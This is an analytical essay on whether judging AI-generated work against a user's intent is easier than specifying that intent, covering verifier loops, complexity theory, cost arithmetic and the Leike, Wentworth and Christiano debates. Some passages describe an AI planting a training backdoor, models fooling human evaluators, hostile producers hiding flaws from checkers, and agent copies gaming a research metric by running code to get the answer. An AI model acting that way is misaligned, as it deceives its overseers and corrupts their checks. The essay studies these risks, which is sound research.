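# Whether checking AI-generated work against a user's intent is easier than specifying that intent

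## Producing, specifying and checking: the three tasks compared

In many AI systems, a language model (the producer) produces work such as code or a report, and a program or another model (the verifier) accepts, rejects or scores it on the user's behalf. This design assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. That assumption is well supported for crisp properties, which a fixed procedure can decide without consulting the user, such as whether a proof is valid or a program type-checks. It is less well supported when correctness depends on the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the work, including what they have not said or not yet thought about. In that case, the user can either write a specification, an explicit statement of what the work must satisfy, before the producer starts, or look at finished attempts and reject them until one suits. It is unclear which takes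 less effort.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model to remove duplicates from a list of integers, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to remove every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model responds with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each. The line runs without errors, and since both answers are lists of integers, no compiler or type-checker can determine which one the user meant.

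Lahiri's remedy is a postcondition, a test that the output must pass. For the user who wants [1, 3, 4], it requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. A machine can use this test to reject [1, 2, 3, 4] at once. But Lahiri stresses that only the user can confirm that this is the right postcondition. Because [4, 3, 1] also passes, a user who cares about order has to add a condition for it.

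### How a verifier-based design works

A verifier-based design is a system that relies on a verifier's verdict to select, correct or train a producer's work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude agents, describes a commercial version that runs as follows:

1. The user makes a request and writes a rubric, a list of written criteria for grading the work.
2. The agent (here the producer) carries out the task.
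3. A separate grader compares the result with the rubric. It works in its own context window, the text a model has in view, so that the agent's reasoning does not sway it.
4. If some criteria fail, the grader's explanation goes back to the agent, which tries again. If they all pass, the loop ends and the user gets the work.

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the loop is attractive because nobody has to review each attempt. The user expresses their intent in step 1 and can apply it again when they look at the output. In between, the loop has only the request and the rubric to work from. If the rubric requires "no duplicates in the output", the grader will pass [1, 2, 3, 4] for both of Lahiri's users, no matter how many rounds it runs or how carefully it checks.

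Researchers on automated planning build the same kind of loop. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a language model suggest plans and a bank of external critics test them. Only the critics guarantee that a released plan is valid. But somebody has to supply the problem specification that the loop starts from. In a follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), either the user provides a complete specification or a language model helps to fill in an incomplete one. The four test domains contain all the necessary information by design. That is a reasonable way to test a planner, but success in those domains is no evidence of how well the method works when users leave things out.

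Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide to the Anthropic feature, are optimistic about how much a user can put in the rubric at the start. They claim that most of what people say in rounds of review is "feedback you could have written down before the agent started." If so, writing the rubric mainly takes effort. But if people find out what they want by looking at attempts, they have to write the rubric too early. Anthropic's earlier advice was more guarded. *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommended a similar loop for cases with clear evaluation criteria.

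### What the theory of NP covers

The idea that checking is easier than producing has a precise form in complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length of the input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP using a checking relation R(x, y), which holds when the proposed solution y solves the problem x. A problem is in NP if the length of its solutions and the number of steps a fixed procedure needs to decide R(x, y) both stay within some polynomial in the length of x.

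Factoring shows the asymmetry. Let x be 8,051 and let R(x, y) mean that y divides x and lies strictly between 1 and x. Given y = 83, one division confirms that R(x, y) holds (8,051 = 83 × 97). Without y, somebody has to search for a divisor. The search is short for a number this small, but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to factor numbers of several hundred digits. Cook points out that such a method would break the RSA encryption that protects transactions on the internet.

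Even here, the asymmetry is partly conjecture. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is what "quickly" means here. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

To include the user, the relation can be written as R(x, y, θ), where x is the request, y is the work, and θ (theta) stands for preferences that only the user holds. In the duplicates example, θ has two possible values, "keep one copy" and "drop repeated numbers". The output [1, 2, 3, 4] satisfies R only under "keep one copy", and [1, 3, 4] only under "drop repeated numbers". The notation has a precedent in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which models a person and a robot working for the same reward. That reward depends on a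 parameter θ that only the person observes, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

The theory of NP has no bearing on how much effort it takes to learn θ. In Cook's definition, the checking procedure is given x and y in full, and the theory counts only the steps it takes after that. θ is in the user's head, not in that input, and learning it takes the user's time and attention, which the theory does not measure. If someone proved that P equals NP and supplied a fast algorithm, a computer could factor enormous numbers quickly, but it still could not tell which of Lahiri's two users had typed the request.

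Once the user writes θ down, the request and the written preferences together form an ordinary problem, and the theory applies again. The formal asymmetry therefore holds after specification, but it does not account for the effort of specifying θ. Cook comes close to this point when discussing what a fast algorithm for NP would do for creative work such as designing aircraft wings or composing music. Cook writes that the question in each case is how far one can find an efficient procedure for recognising a good result. If the work has to suit a particular person, that procedure also needs θ.

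### Three costs and a simple rule

This section distinguishes the effort needed to produce the work (G), to specify it (S), and to check one attempt (V).

The usual slogan compares verification (V) with generation (G). Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

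When a user hands production to an AI system, the system does most of the work that G measures. The user still has to decide whether to spend their own time on S or on V, and knowing that V is small relative to G is not enough to settle that. Wei's account of which tasks suit AI training sets this issue aside, because its first condition is that everyone agrees what good solutions are, which amounts to a θ that is the same for everybody. In the Instagram example, a layperson can quickly tell whether a website works, but the account leaves out whether it is the website a client had in mind, which the layperson cannot check.

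When does checking beat specifying? Let p be the chance that any one attempt is right, and suppose that attempts are independent of one another. The user checks one attempt for certain. With probability 1 − p it is wrong and they are back where they started, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs V to check. Getting acceptable work by checking therefore costs V/p on average, and checking is cheaper than specifying when

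V/p < S.

As a hypothetical example, suppose checking an attempt takes V = 5 minutes and writing a specification takes S = 30 minutes. If half of all attempts are right (p = 0.5), the expected checking time is 5/0.5 = 10 minutes, which is less than the time needed to write the specification. If one attempt in twenty is right (p = 0.05), the expected checking time is 5/0.05 = 100 minutes, more than three times as long as writing the specification. The two take equal time when p = V/S, here one in six. Checking can therefore take longer overall even when each check takes only a sixth as long as writing the specification.

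Other papers apply the same arithmetic to money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the price of one attempt by a model's success rate to get the expected price of a correct answer, which is infinite if the model never succeeds. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, adds the cost of a reviewer's time to the price of each attempt. It assumes the reviewer spends 20 seconds per image and earns $50 an hour, so each review costs about 28 cents, whether or not the image is good.

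The comparison depends heavily on p, which falls quickly as the user leaves more unsaid. If the request leaves five separate choices unstated and the producer guesses each one correctly nine times in ten, p is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and checking takes 8 or 9 minutes. With twenty such choices, p is about 0.12 and checking takes 41 minutes. On these figures, checking loses its advantage at around seventeen choices, so being right 90 percent of the time about each detail is not good enough for a long brief with many unstated preferences.

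The rule also fails when p varies from case to case. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, considers a mix of tasks in which half succeed nine times in ten and half succeed one time in ten. The average p is 0.5, but most of the easy tasks succeed on the first attempt, so 90 percent of the tasks left for a second attempt are hard. With up to two attempts allowed, each completed task costs about 2.5 times the price of an attempt, compared with 2 times if every task had p = 0.5. Huang also reran the records of one coding agent on 500 software tasks. The first attempt cost about $0.70 per completed task, while a fourth attempt cost about $10 per additional completed task.

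The advice changes if we replace Huang's tasks with users, half with common tastes and half with unusual ones. Checking until an attempt suits the user now takes 5.6 attempts on average, or 28 minutes, which is almost as long as the 30 minutes needed to write the specification. A user who has just rejected one attempt probably has unusual tastes and should expect another 46 minutes of checking, so they should write the specification instead. Checking one attempt and writing the specification only if it is rejected takes 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 minutes on average, less than either method alone.

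The rule makes two more simplifications, which bias it in opposite directions. First, it leaves out the time users will in practice spend checking the result after writing a specification. If the specification raises p to 0.9, that route takes 30 + 5/0.9, or about 36 minutes, and the break-even point drops from 0.17 to 0.14, which slightly favors checking. Second, the rule assumes error-free checking, so V/p omits the harm from any false acceptance (approval of work that does not meet the user's intent) and makes checking look better than it is.

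Specifying and checking can also make each other easier. Wei observes that work done in advance can make checking easier: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves reading the code. In the terms used here, the user takes on some S to reduce V. Checking can also improve the specification. Huang's retries start from scratch each time, but a user who says why they rejected an attempt adds to the specification, and the next attempt should have a better chance of succeeding.

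Much of the disagreement about intent is over which values to use in this rule. Those who think people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it expect a low V and a very high S. Others hold that when the user has not settled what they want, there is no definite θ to check against, so checking achieves less than it appears to. Some researchers expect S to fall, because a system can turn intent into tests and ask the user about them one at a time.

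### Two meanings of "generation-verification gap"

The technical literature discusses much of this under the name "generation-verification gap". *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that researchers apply the term to several distinct phenomena, and it separates factual recall, computation and aesthetic judgement. More confusingly, two common definitions of the gap run in opposite directions.

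*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the average quality of a model's outputs after they are filtered or reweighted using a verifier's scores, minus the average quality of the raw outputs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the gap is positive when picking from several candidates gives the correct answer more often than a single try does. Under both definitions, a large gap means the verifier is improving the results. A gain is not guaranteed, even on well-defined problems. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers to mathematics questions, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every scoring method.

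*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of the model's candidate answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. Under this definition, a large gap means that the verifier often fails to pick a correct answer when one is available.

Suppose a model gets 40 percent of questions right on a single try, and produces at least one right answer in ten tries for 90 percent of them. A verifier that picks a right answer for 70 percent of the questions gains 30 points over a single try and falls 20 points short of the maximum. If the verifier improves to 85 percent, the gain grows to 45 points and the shortfall shrinks to 5. Since either difference can be called the gap, papers can report the same improvement as widening the gap or closing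 it.

S does not appear in either definition, and both require a standard of correctness that is set before the verifier starts. In mathematics, the answer key provides it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, apply the gain definition to short fiction, which has no answer key, and use a quality score Q(x, y) from a stronger model, GPT-5.2. They found that a small model could pick out the better of its own stories by that standard, and that the advantage grew with the number of stories it chose from. After they trained the model on its own comparisons, human evaluators gave it a 70.5 percent win rate over the original. This is decent evidence that recognising generally better fiction is easier for a model than writing it. But Q depends only on the prompt and the story, so for a given prompt, a story gets the same score whoever asked for it.

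## The case that people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it

The short-fiction result fits Jan Leike's broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that people can tell good work from bad with far less effort than it takes to produce good work. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made this claim in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike was writing about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and hoped that AI could do most of it while people checked the work.

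Applied to intent, the principle suggests that the producer can make several attempts and the user can pick the one they like, without anyone having to say in advance what would make it good.

### Leike's five domains

Leike argues that the principle holds in five different areas, starting with formal problems such as those in NP. In sport and games, he argues, spectators would not watch if they could not tell who won, who is ahead and who is playing well. Playing well also has to be hard enough that the best players stand out from nearly everyone watching them. Someone watching the strategy game StarCraft can see who is ahead from the players' units and economy. A chess spectator can count the pieces left on the board, although Leike admits that judging a position well can be difficult.

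Consumer products come closest to the question of intent. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and Leike thinks this applies to how nice a phone is to hold as well as to how much memory it has. Leike also gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to check whether a supplement contains what its label claims, so they can only take it and see how they feel, and low-quality products often flood such markets. Two other alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued over how well buyers judge even ordinary household products.

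Leike's argument about jobs is economic. No company could practically put as much effort into evaluating an employee's work as the employee puts into doing it. He argues that companies still get some signal from evaluation, though not necessarily a perfect one. If they got none, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that put little effort into performance reviews should be outcompeting those that take them seriously. This is weaker evidence than the phone example, because companies can keep holding reviews that do little good out of habit or for legal reasons.

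The fifth domain is academic research, for which Leike has figures.

These domains differ in whose standard the work has to meet. A proof or a football match has rules that are the same for everyone, so θ, the preferences that only the user holds, plays no part. A phone buyer holds θ and also judges the phone, so nobody has to communicate the preference. A manager reviewing work they assigned is in much the same position.

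All five examples compare checking (V) with producing (G), but the user is choosing between checking and specifying (S). Building a phone differs greatly from describing the one you want, and a buyer can write "under 170 grams, with a battery that lasts all day" in a few seconds. To get from "checking is easier than producing" to "checking is easier than specifying", the position needs a further premise, that people have some tacit preferences, which show in their judgements but are hard to put into words. A preference for how a phone feels in the hand is a good candidate.

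Some of Leike's other evidence comes closer to supporting that premise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, so nobody has to write a formula for a good output. Leike recalls that nobody had clearly shown at scale that an AI system could learn a fuzzy goal until OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise text. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 50,000 human comparisons. This improved people's preference scores more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

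People's judgements evidently contained information that nobody had written down as a formula. But today's models can follow a brief in plain English, which is much easier to write than a formula. The success of RLHF therefore does not show that S is high for a user who only has to write a brief. InstructGPT was also trained to match its labellers' overall preferences, not the θ of any one user.

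### Signatures, hashed dogs and hostile work

Leike lists exceptions to the principle. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is also easy to hash a picture of a dog, which means using a function to turn the file into a string of seemingly random characters, but very hard to tell from the string that the picture showed a dog. Leike raised the signature example again in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and an audience member replied that the reverse is true of digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can make.

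These cases differ in what the checker knows. The person who hashed the picture has the picture, but the checker has only the string. With a digital signature, the checker has the public key needed to verify it. When work has to match a user's intent, the user has the information that another checker would lack. The exceptions therefore do not count against users who check work themselves, but they do count against a verifier that checks on a user's behalf. A verifier that has not been told θ is like a bank clerk who has to approve a signature without a specimen to compare it with.

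Leike's main caveat concerns work designed to fool the checker. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would read the training code and miss the flaw. Leike also doubts that reviewing code is always easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot safely run it. Rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

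The caveat also applies to producers with no hostile aim. If training rewards a producer for winning the checker's approval, it rewards both real improvements and flaws that the checker overlooks. Leike expects that models will at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

### What the peer-review figures show

Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). Reviewing therefore takes about one-eightieth of the effort, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, which Leike calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

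Two committees that chose papers at random would also agree quite often, because both would reject most papers. If each accepted a quarter of the papers, they would both accept about 6 percent (0.25²) and both reject about 56 percent (0.75²), so they would agree on 62.5 percent. The real committees agreed on 77 percent, 14.5 points above chance out of a possible 37.5. Assuming that acceptance rate, they achieved about 39 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance, a measure called Cohen's kappa.

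If the committees disagree on 23 percent of papers and each accepts 25 percent, then each accepts 11.5 percent that the other rejects, and both accept the same 13.5 percent. An author whose paper one committee accepts therefore has a 54 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 25 percent if decisions were random. The reviewers are clearly recognising something, but each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepts.

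The NeurIPS committees' 77 percent agreement falls within the range for people who label model outputs for OpenAI, who agree with one another about 70–80 percent of the time, though Leike says the committees' agreement is much higher. If the labellers were choosing the better of two outputs, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and they achieved 40 to 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond that. In that case, after correcting for chance, they agreed at least as well as the committees did.

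The comparison depends more on another figure. Leike reports that the committees agreed 94 percent of the time on accepting papers with an oral or spotlight rating, which the conference gives to its most highly regarded work. If one committee accepted 94 percent of the papers that the other rated this highly, the best work is easy to recognise. If the figure instead means that they agreed on which papers deserved the rating, it is very weak evidence of that, because two committees that each gave the rating to a random 3 percent of papers would agree about as often.

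The figures support a modest version of the claim. Reviewers detect quality with a small fraction of the effort needed to produce it, but much less reliably than one would expect from the 77 percent figure. The committees also applied a conference's standards, and neither had to decide whether a paper was what a particular reader wanted. Leike concludes only that the principle seems true for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

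### How Leike has qualified the claim since

Leike has repeated the principle several times, with qualifications that matter for intent. In the 2023 talk, Leike hoped that machines would eventually do all the intellectual labour of evaluation so that people could focus on expressing their preferences, but added that this is "actually very hard" when the task is complex and people need to understand what is going on. Checking therefore has two parts, working out what the work does and deciding whether one wants it. An AI assistant can do much of the first part, but the user still has to do the second.

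Later that year, in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that research can be easier to evaluate than to do and still not be easy to evaluate. Leike's example was a model that points out possible bugs in code. Even with that help, it can be unclear whether something is a bug, because the code is usually meant to match a description in ordinary language, whose meaning is somewhat vague. Lahiri's duplicates problem has the same difficulty.

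Leike also told Filan about a preliminary experiment in which people who could not code tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help, but did not know how to ask the right questions. This seriously weakens the idea that users can simply judge what they get, because many people use AI systems for the work they know least about.

By 2024, some experiments had tested how much AI assistance helps people judge work. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) repeated that evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research", and described two experiments from OpenAI. In one, people had to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. Those with a critic model to point out bugs did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out noise. Leike's verdict was "a resounding 'maybe'".

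In the other experiment, people had 45 seconds to judge a model's solution to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers trained the model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions as training went on. When they also trained it to convince a small verifier, people judged more accurately and quickly, but the model performed well below its potential. V therefore depends partly on how developers train the producer, and training for better work can make the work harder to check. Both experiments used tasks with a definite right answer, so unstated preferences did not cause the difficulty.

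*Alignment is not solved*, which Leike published in January 2026 after moving to Anthropic, looks back on the optimism of 2022. It neither repeats the principle by name nor withdraws it. Leike is more optimistic about alignment than before, but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite a large research effort on them in 2025. Leike also thinks research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, might delay automation because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. This is in tension with the claim that research is easier to judge than to do. One workaround Leike suggests is to write a careful rubric, train against it and refine it until models can no longer exploit it easily, which moves much of the work back to specifying.

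Cheap production makes checking even more important. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on a research problem with a numerical measure of success. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 out of 1 after seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, costing about $22 per hour of research. Anthropic concludes that evaluation, rather than generation, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

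Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and some of the copies still tried to game it. On a coding task, one copy ran the code to get the answer it was supposed to predict.

### Wei's verifier's law

Wei turns the asymmetry between checking and producing into a prediction about AI training. According to what Wei calls verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

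1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. It meets all five conditions, and Google's AlphaEvolve system has made progress on it by proposing many candidates and scoring each one.

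A wedding speech is different because the guests would disagree about what makes a good one, and what the speaker wants may depend on family history that no one else knows. Much other work that depends on intent fails the first condition in the same way, including gifts, room layouts, personal letters and any report whose emphasis depends on who will read it. The law does not predict that AI will solve such tasks.

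The evidence Wei cites for the law also leaves out tasks where people disagree about what is good. Most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei notes that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore collected much less evidence on tasks where people disagree about what is good than on tasks where they agree.

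Wei's layperson can check a website like Instagram without a written specification only because people who use the web already agree on what a working site does. They expect pages to load, passwords to work and uploaded photos to appear. If the client wanted photos in the order people posted them, but the developers ranked them by popularity, a layperson would still report that the site works.

The first condition is stricter than it needs to be for work that only has to please one person, because it is enough for that person to recognise a good solution when they see it. But then nobody else can do the checking, which makes the second and third conditions hard to meet. In Rubric Curriculum RL, Motwani and colleagues' method for training a model to write fiction, the model writes eight stories for a prompt and a judge compares all 28 pairs. Even with only one prompt and one criterion per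 step, 1,000 training steps would require 28,000 comparisons. At a minute each, these would take one person nearly twelve 40-hour weeks, so in practice the judge has to be a model.

### Picking the better story

Rubric Curriculum RL is the most direct test so far of whether recognising good work is easier than producing it when there is no answer key. Motwani and colleagues tested whether two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, could pick out the best of their own stories. For each prompt, the model wrote N stories independently and then compared every pair. The story that won the most comparisons became its pick, and GPT-5.2 judged that pick against five other stories written for the same prompt.

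Random picks would have won about half the time. The models' picks won more than half the time from N = 2 upward, and the 8B model had a higher win rate than the 4B model at every N. But GPT-5.2's judgments stood in for true quality, so the result might partly reflect similarity between the models' judgments and GPT-5.2's, which may differ from those of human readers.

For the case of two stories, Motwani and colleagues split the benefit of choosing into two factors:

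gain = μ × ν.

μ is the average difference in quality between two stories for the same prompt, and ν is the judge's chance of preferring the better story minus one half, averaged with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge always has a 70 percent chance of preferring the better one, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

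The formula also implies that even a person who recognises perfectly what they want gains almost nothing by choosing among drafts that are all alike, because μ is then close to zero. This can easily happen with intent, because a producer that misreads a request may misread it the same way every time. If every attempt at Lahiri's problem keeps one copy of each number, a user who wants [1, 3, 4] will recognise that all the attempts are wrong but will have nothing better to pick.

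Motwani and colleagues then used such comparisons to train the 4B model. A frozen copy of the original model judged the stories against each other on one written criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, with the other half split equally among the earlier ones. This changing list of criteria is the "curriculum" in the method's name.

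The trained model's 70.5 percent win rate came from three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs of stories in random order. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of the comparisons. If each had independently favored the trained model at the average rate, they would have been unanimous only about 38 percent of the time. People evidently share much of their taste in short fiction, and a small model's own judgements can move its writing towards that taste.

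The same figures are consistent with differences in individual taste. When three people choose between two stories and do not all agree, two of the three pairs disagree, so any two annotators disagreed on about 19 percent of the comparisons on average. The study treats this disagreement as noise around a common standard, although some of it may be the part of θ that varies between readers. None of the annotators had requested a story, so the experiment measured general appeal rather than any individual user's intent.

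Motwani and colleagues also tried training with a static rubric, a fixed list of criteria like one a user might write before work begins. The judge scored each story against the whole list. The model's training score rose almost to its maximum, but its win rate in a separate test, FictionBench, did not improve consistently. The model still ended up better than the original, with a win rate of 57.5 percent, but it had mostly stopped improving while its training score kept rising. Its stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

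Similarly, when the researchers trained models on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, while overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The criteria, such as plot coherence and character development, were reasonable, but after enough training, better performance on them no longer meant a better story.

With the same static rubric, the FictionBench win rate rose from 57.5 to 69.6 percent when the judge compared stories instead of scoring them. The full method reached 73.9 percent, but the curriculum without comparisons reached only 55.7 percent. Comparisons mattered much less on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where the curriculum improved the model's score by 13.4 percent without them and 14.6 percent with them. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects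 of a treatment, being easier to verify than whether a story has a clear plot structure.

Choosing between two pieces of work helped most where the written criteria were least precise. This is the study's best evidence for the view that judging work is easier than describing what is wanted. However, it comes from one small model and two kinds of task, and the judge in the training runs still had a written criterion for every comparison.

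## The case that unstated intent leaves nothing definite to check

A judge who picks the better of two stories needs a standard, even if nobody has written it down. In two posts about whether people can delegate alignment research to AI systems, John Wentworth argues that people who delegate work often lack a reliable one, because they do not understand what they want or know which features of the work to look at. Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful about such delegation, answered the first post in detail but did not reply to the second.

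### A program that halts

The first post, Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, addresses people whose intuitions come from the theory of NP. Wentworth says that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can suggest at most that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation."

His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one that prints a single word will do. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine this for every program.

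Several commenters thought this comparison unfair because it compares writing one program with judging all programs. One suggested a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make, but checking a very large one requires factoring it, unless the producer supplies the factors. Another commenter likewise suggested that the producer should supply a proof that the program halts, and that the user could reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

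Christiano also thought that users could send work back. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to approve. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an agreed meaning of "tall", but the user can just ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can ask for a different program instead of working out whether this one halts.

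A user who does this rejects some acceptable work to avoid approving anything doubtful, so they need more attempts. In the earlier example, each check took 5 minutes and half of all attempts were right, so the user spent an average of 10 minutes checking before approving one. If the user can recognise only one in five of the right attempts and rejects the rest, only one attempt in ten passes and the average rises to 50 minutes. The producer can reduce this time by making work that is obviously right, just as a programmer asked for a program that halts would write one that obviously does.

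The sand pile is also an easy case because the user knows that a taller pile always meets the requirement more clearly. Someone who wants a letter to sound friendly but professional has no equally safe change to ask for, since making a borderline draft friendlier may make it less professional. They can still send the draft back, but they cannot be sure that the next one will be easier to judge.

### Work that fools the checker

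Wentworth answered that the producer may be selecting for work that fools the checker. In his view, checking whether programs halt is hard because the checker has to cope with every program anyone might submit, and a hostile producer will look for one that the checker gets wrong. Sending back doubtful work then helps little, because the work such a producer finds will not look doubtful to the checker or to the person relying on it.

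Wentworth applied this to peer review, Christiano's everyday example of a case where checking is easier. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error meant a death sentence. This reply is fair because it holds the writer and the reviewer to the same standard, but it does not help with a producer that hides errors on purpose.

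Christiano's answer to that problem is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has correctly pointed it out, which AI systems could do. He agrees that verifying that an arbitrary program is secure is much harder than writing a secure one, since the defender has to search the whole program for a weakness that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he asked for an example of software with a weakness that stays hard to confirm even after it is pointed out. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation.

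Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has found a real flaw in another's argument. A commenter objected that juries may go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them. Christiano replied to Wentworth that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that someone who claims to have found a security weakness can prove it by carrying out the attack.

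Christiano has the stronger argument about software. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, one would expect to find many that take a hundred hours to confirm, and a successful attack convinces even people who could not follow the reasoning behind it. A complaint about intent can't be demonstrated this way. If a critic says that a report puts its emphasis in the wrong place, nobody can run the report to find out, so the user has to decide whether the complaint matters to them. That decision can be very quick. A user who wants [1, 3, 4] from Lahiri's duplicates problem will agree at once when someone points out that the 2 is still there. But the critic has to guess which complaints are worth raising, which requires knowing something about the user's preferences (θ).

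Another commenter noticed a gap in Christiano's answer, which is that confirming flaws one at a time does not show that none are left. If an AI system reports real flaws but nobody can trust it when it reports none, the user can keep fixing the work and still not know when the work does what they want.

### Goods that are bad in ways the buyer does not notice

The argument in the second post, Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), does not require a hostile producer. A "delta" is a small difference in belief that accounts for many larger disagreements. Wentworth's best guess is that he and Christiano differ over whether checking solutions is generally easy.

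Wentworth gives the example of things in his own house, such as his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed. These flaws would make his life worse, and he would have been better off paying extra to have them fixed. Since buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI systems' alignment research to go wrong in the same way.

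Wentworth explained in the comments that he was thinking of things like desks. Many times over the years, he has noticed his neck getting sore at a desk. The screen was at an awkward angle, but he had adjusted his neck without thinking, and the pain came much later. He then had to do some examination to find the cause. He thinks the same is true of most chairs, keyboards and mice.

The desk is a good example because the standard is not in doubt. Nobody wants a sore neck, and Wentworth could have written "must not hurt my neck" before he bought anything. He failed to notice that the desk did not meet the standard, because the evidence arrived too late and he did not know where to look.

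Wentworth expects such flaws to be common but offers no survey, and says that testing this would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many products in depth. One commenter had the opposite impression, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever ideas they had missed. They also pointed out that anyone who puts enough effort into a product can find a way to improve it, so what matters is how much effort that takes. If it takes forty hours of research to find out that a chair could be better, a buyer with one hour to spare may still have chosen well.

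A further objection is that people can easily tell that a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper, although they could not make any of these things. Wentworth agrees, and says that it is usually easy to get someone else to make a thing with easily checked properties. But those properties usually leave out something that matters to the buyer. He is also inclined to accept a stronger claim, that the hard-to-check properties become the main bottleneck because people can delegate the rest.

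The fixed list of criteria in Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiment fell short in the same way.

### "Easier" and "easy"

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, rather than the claim that checking is easier than producing. Reviewing a conference paper is not easy, for example, but it takes far less work than writing one. Shah says that unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator matter little to him unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

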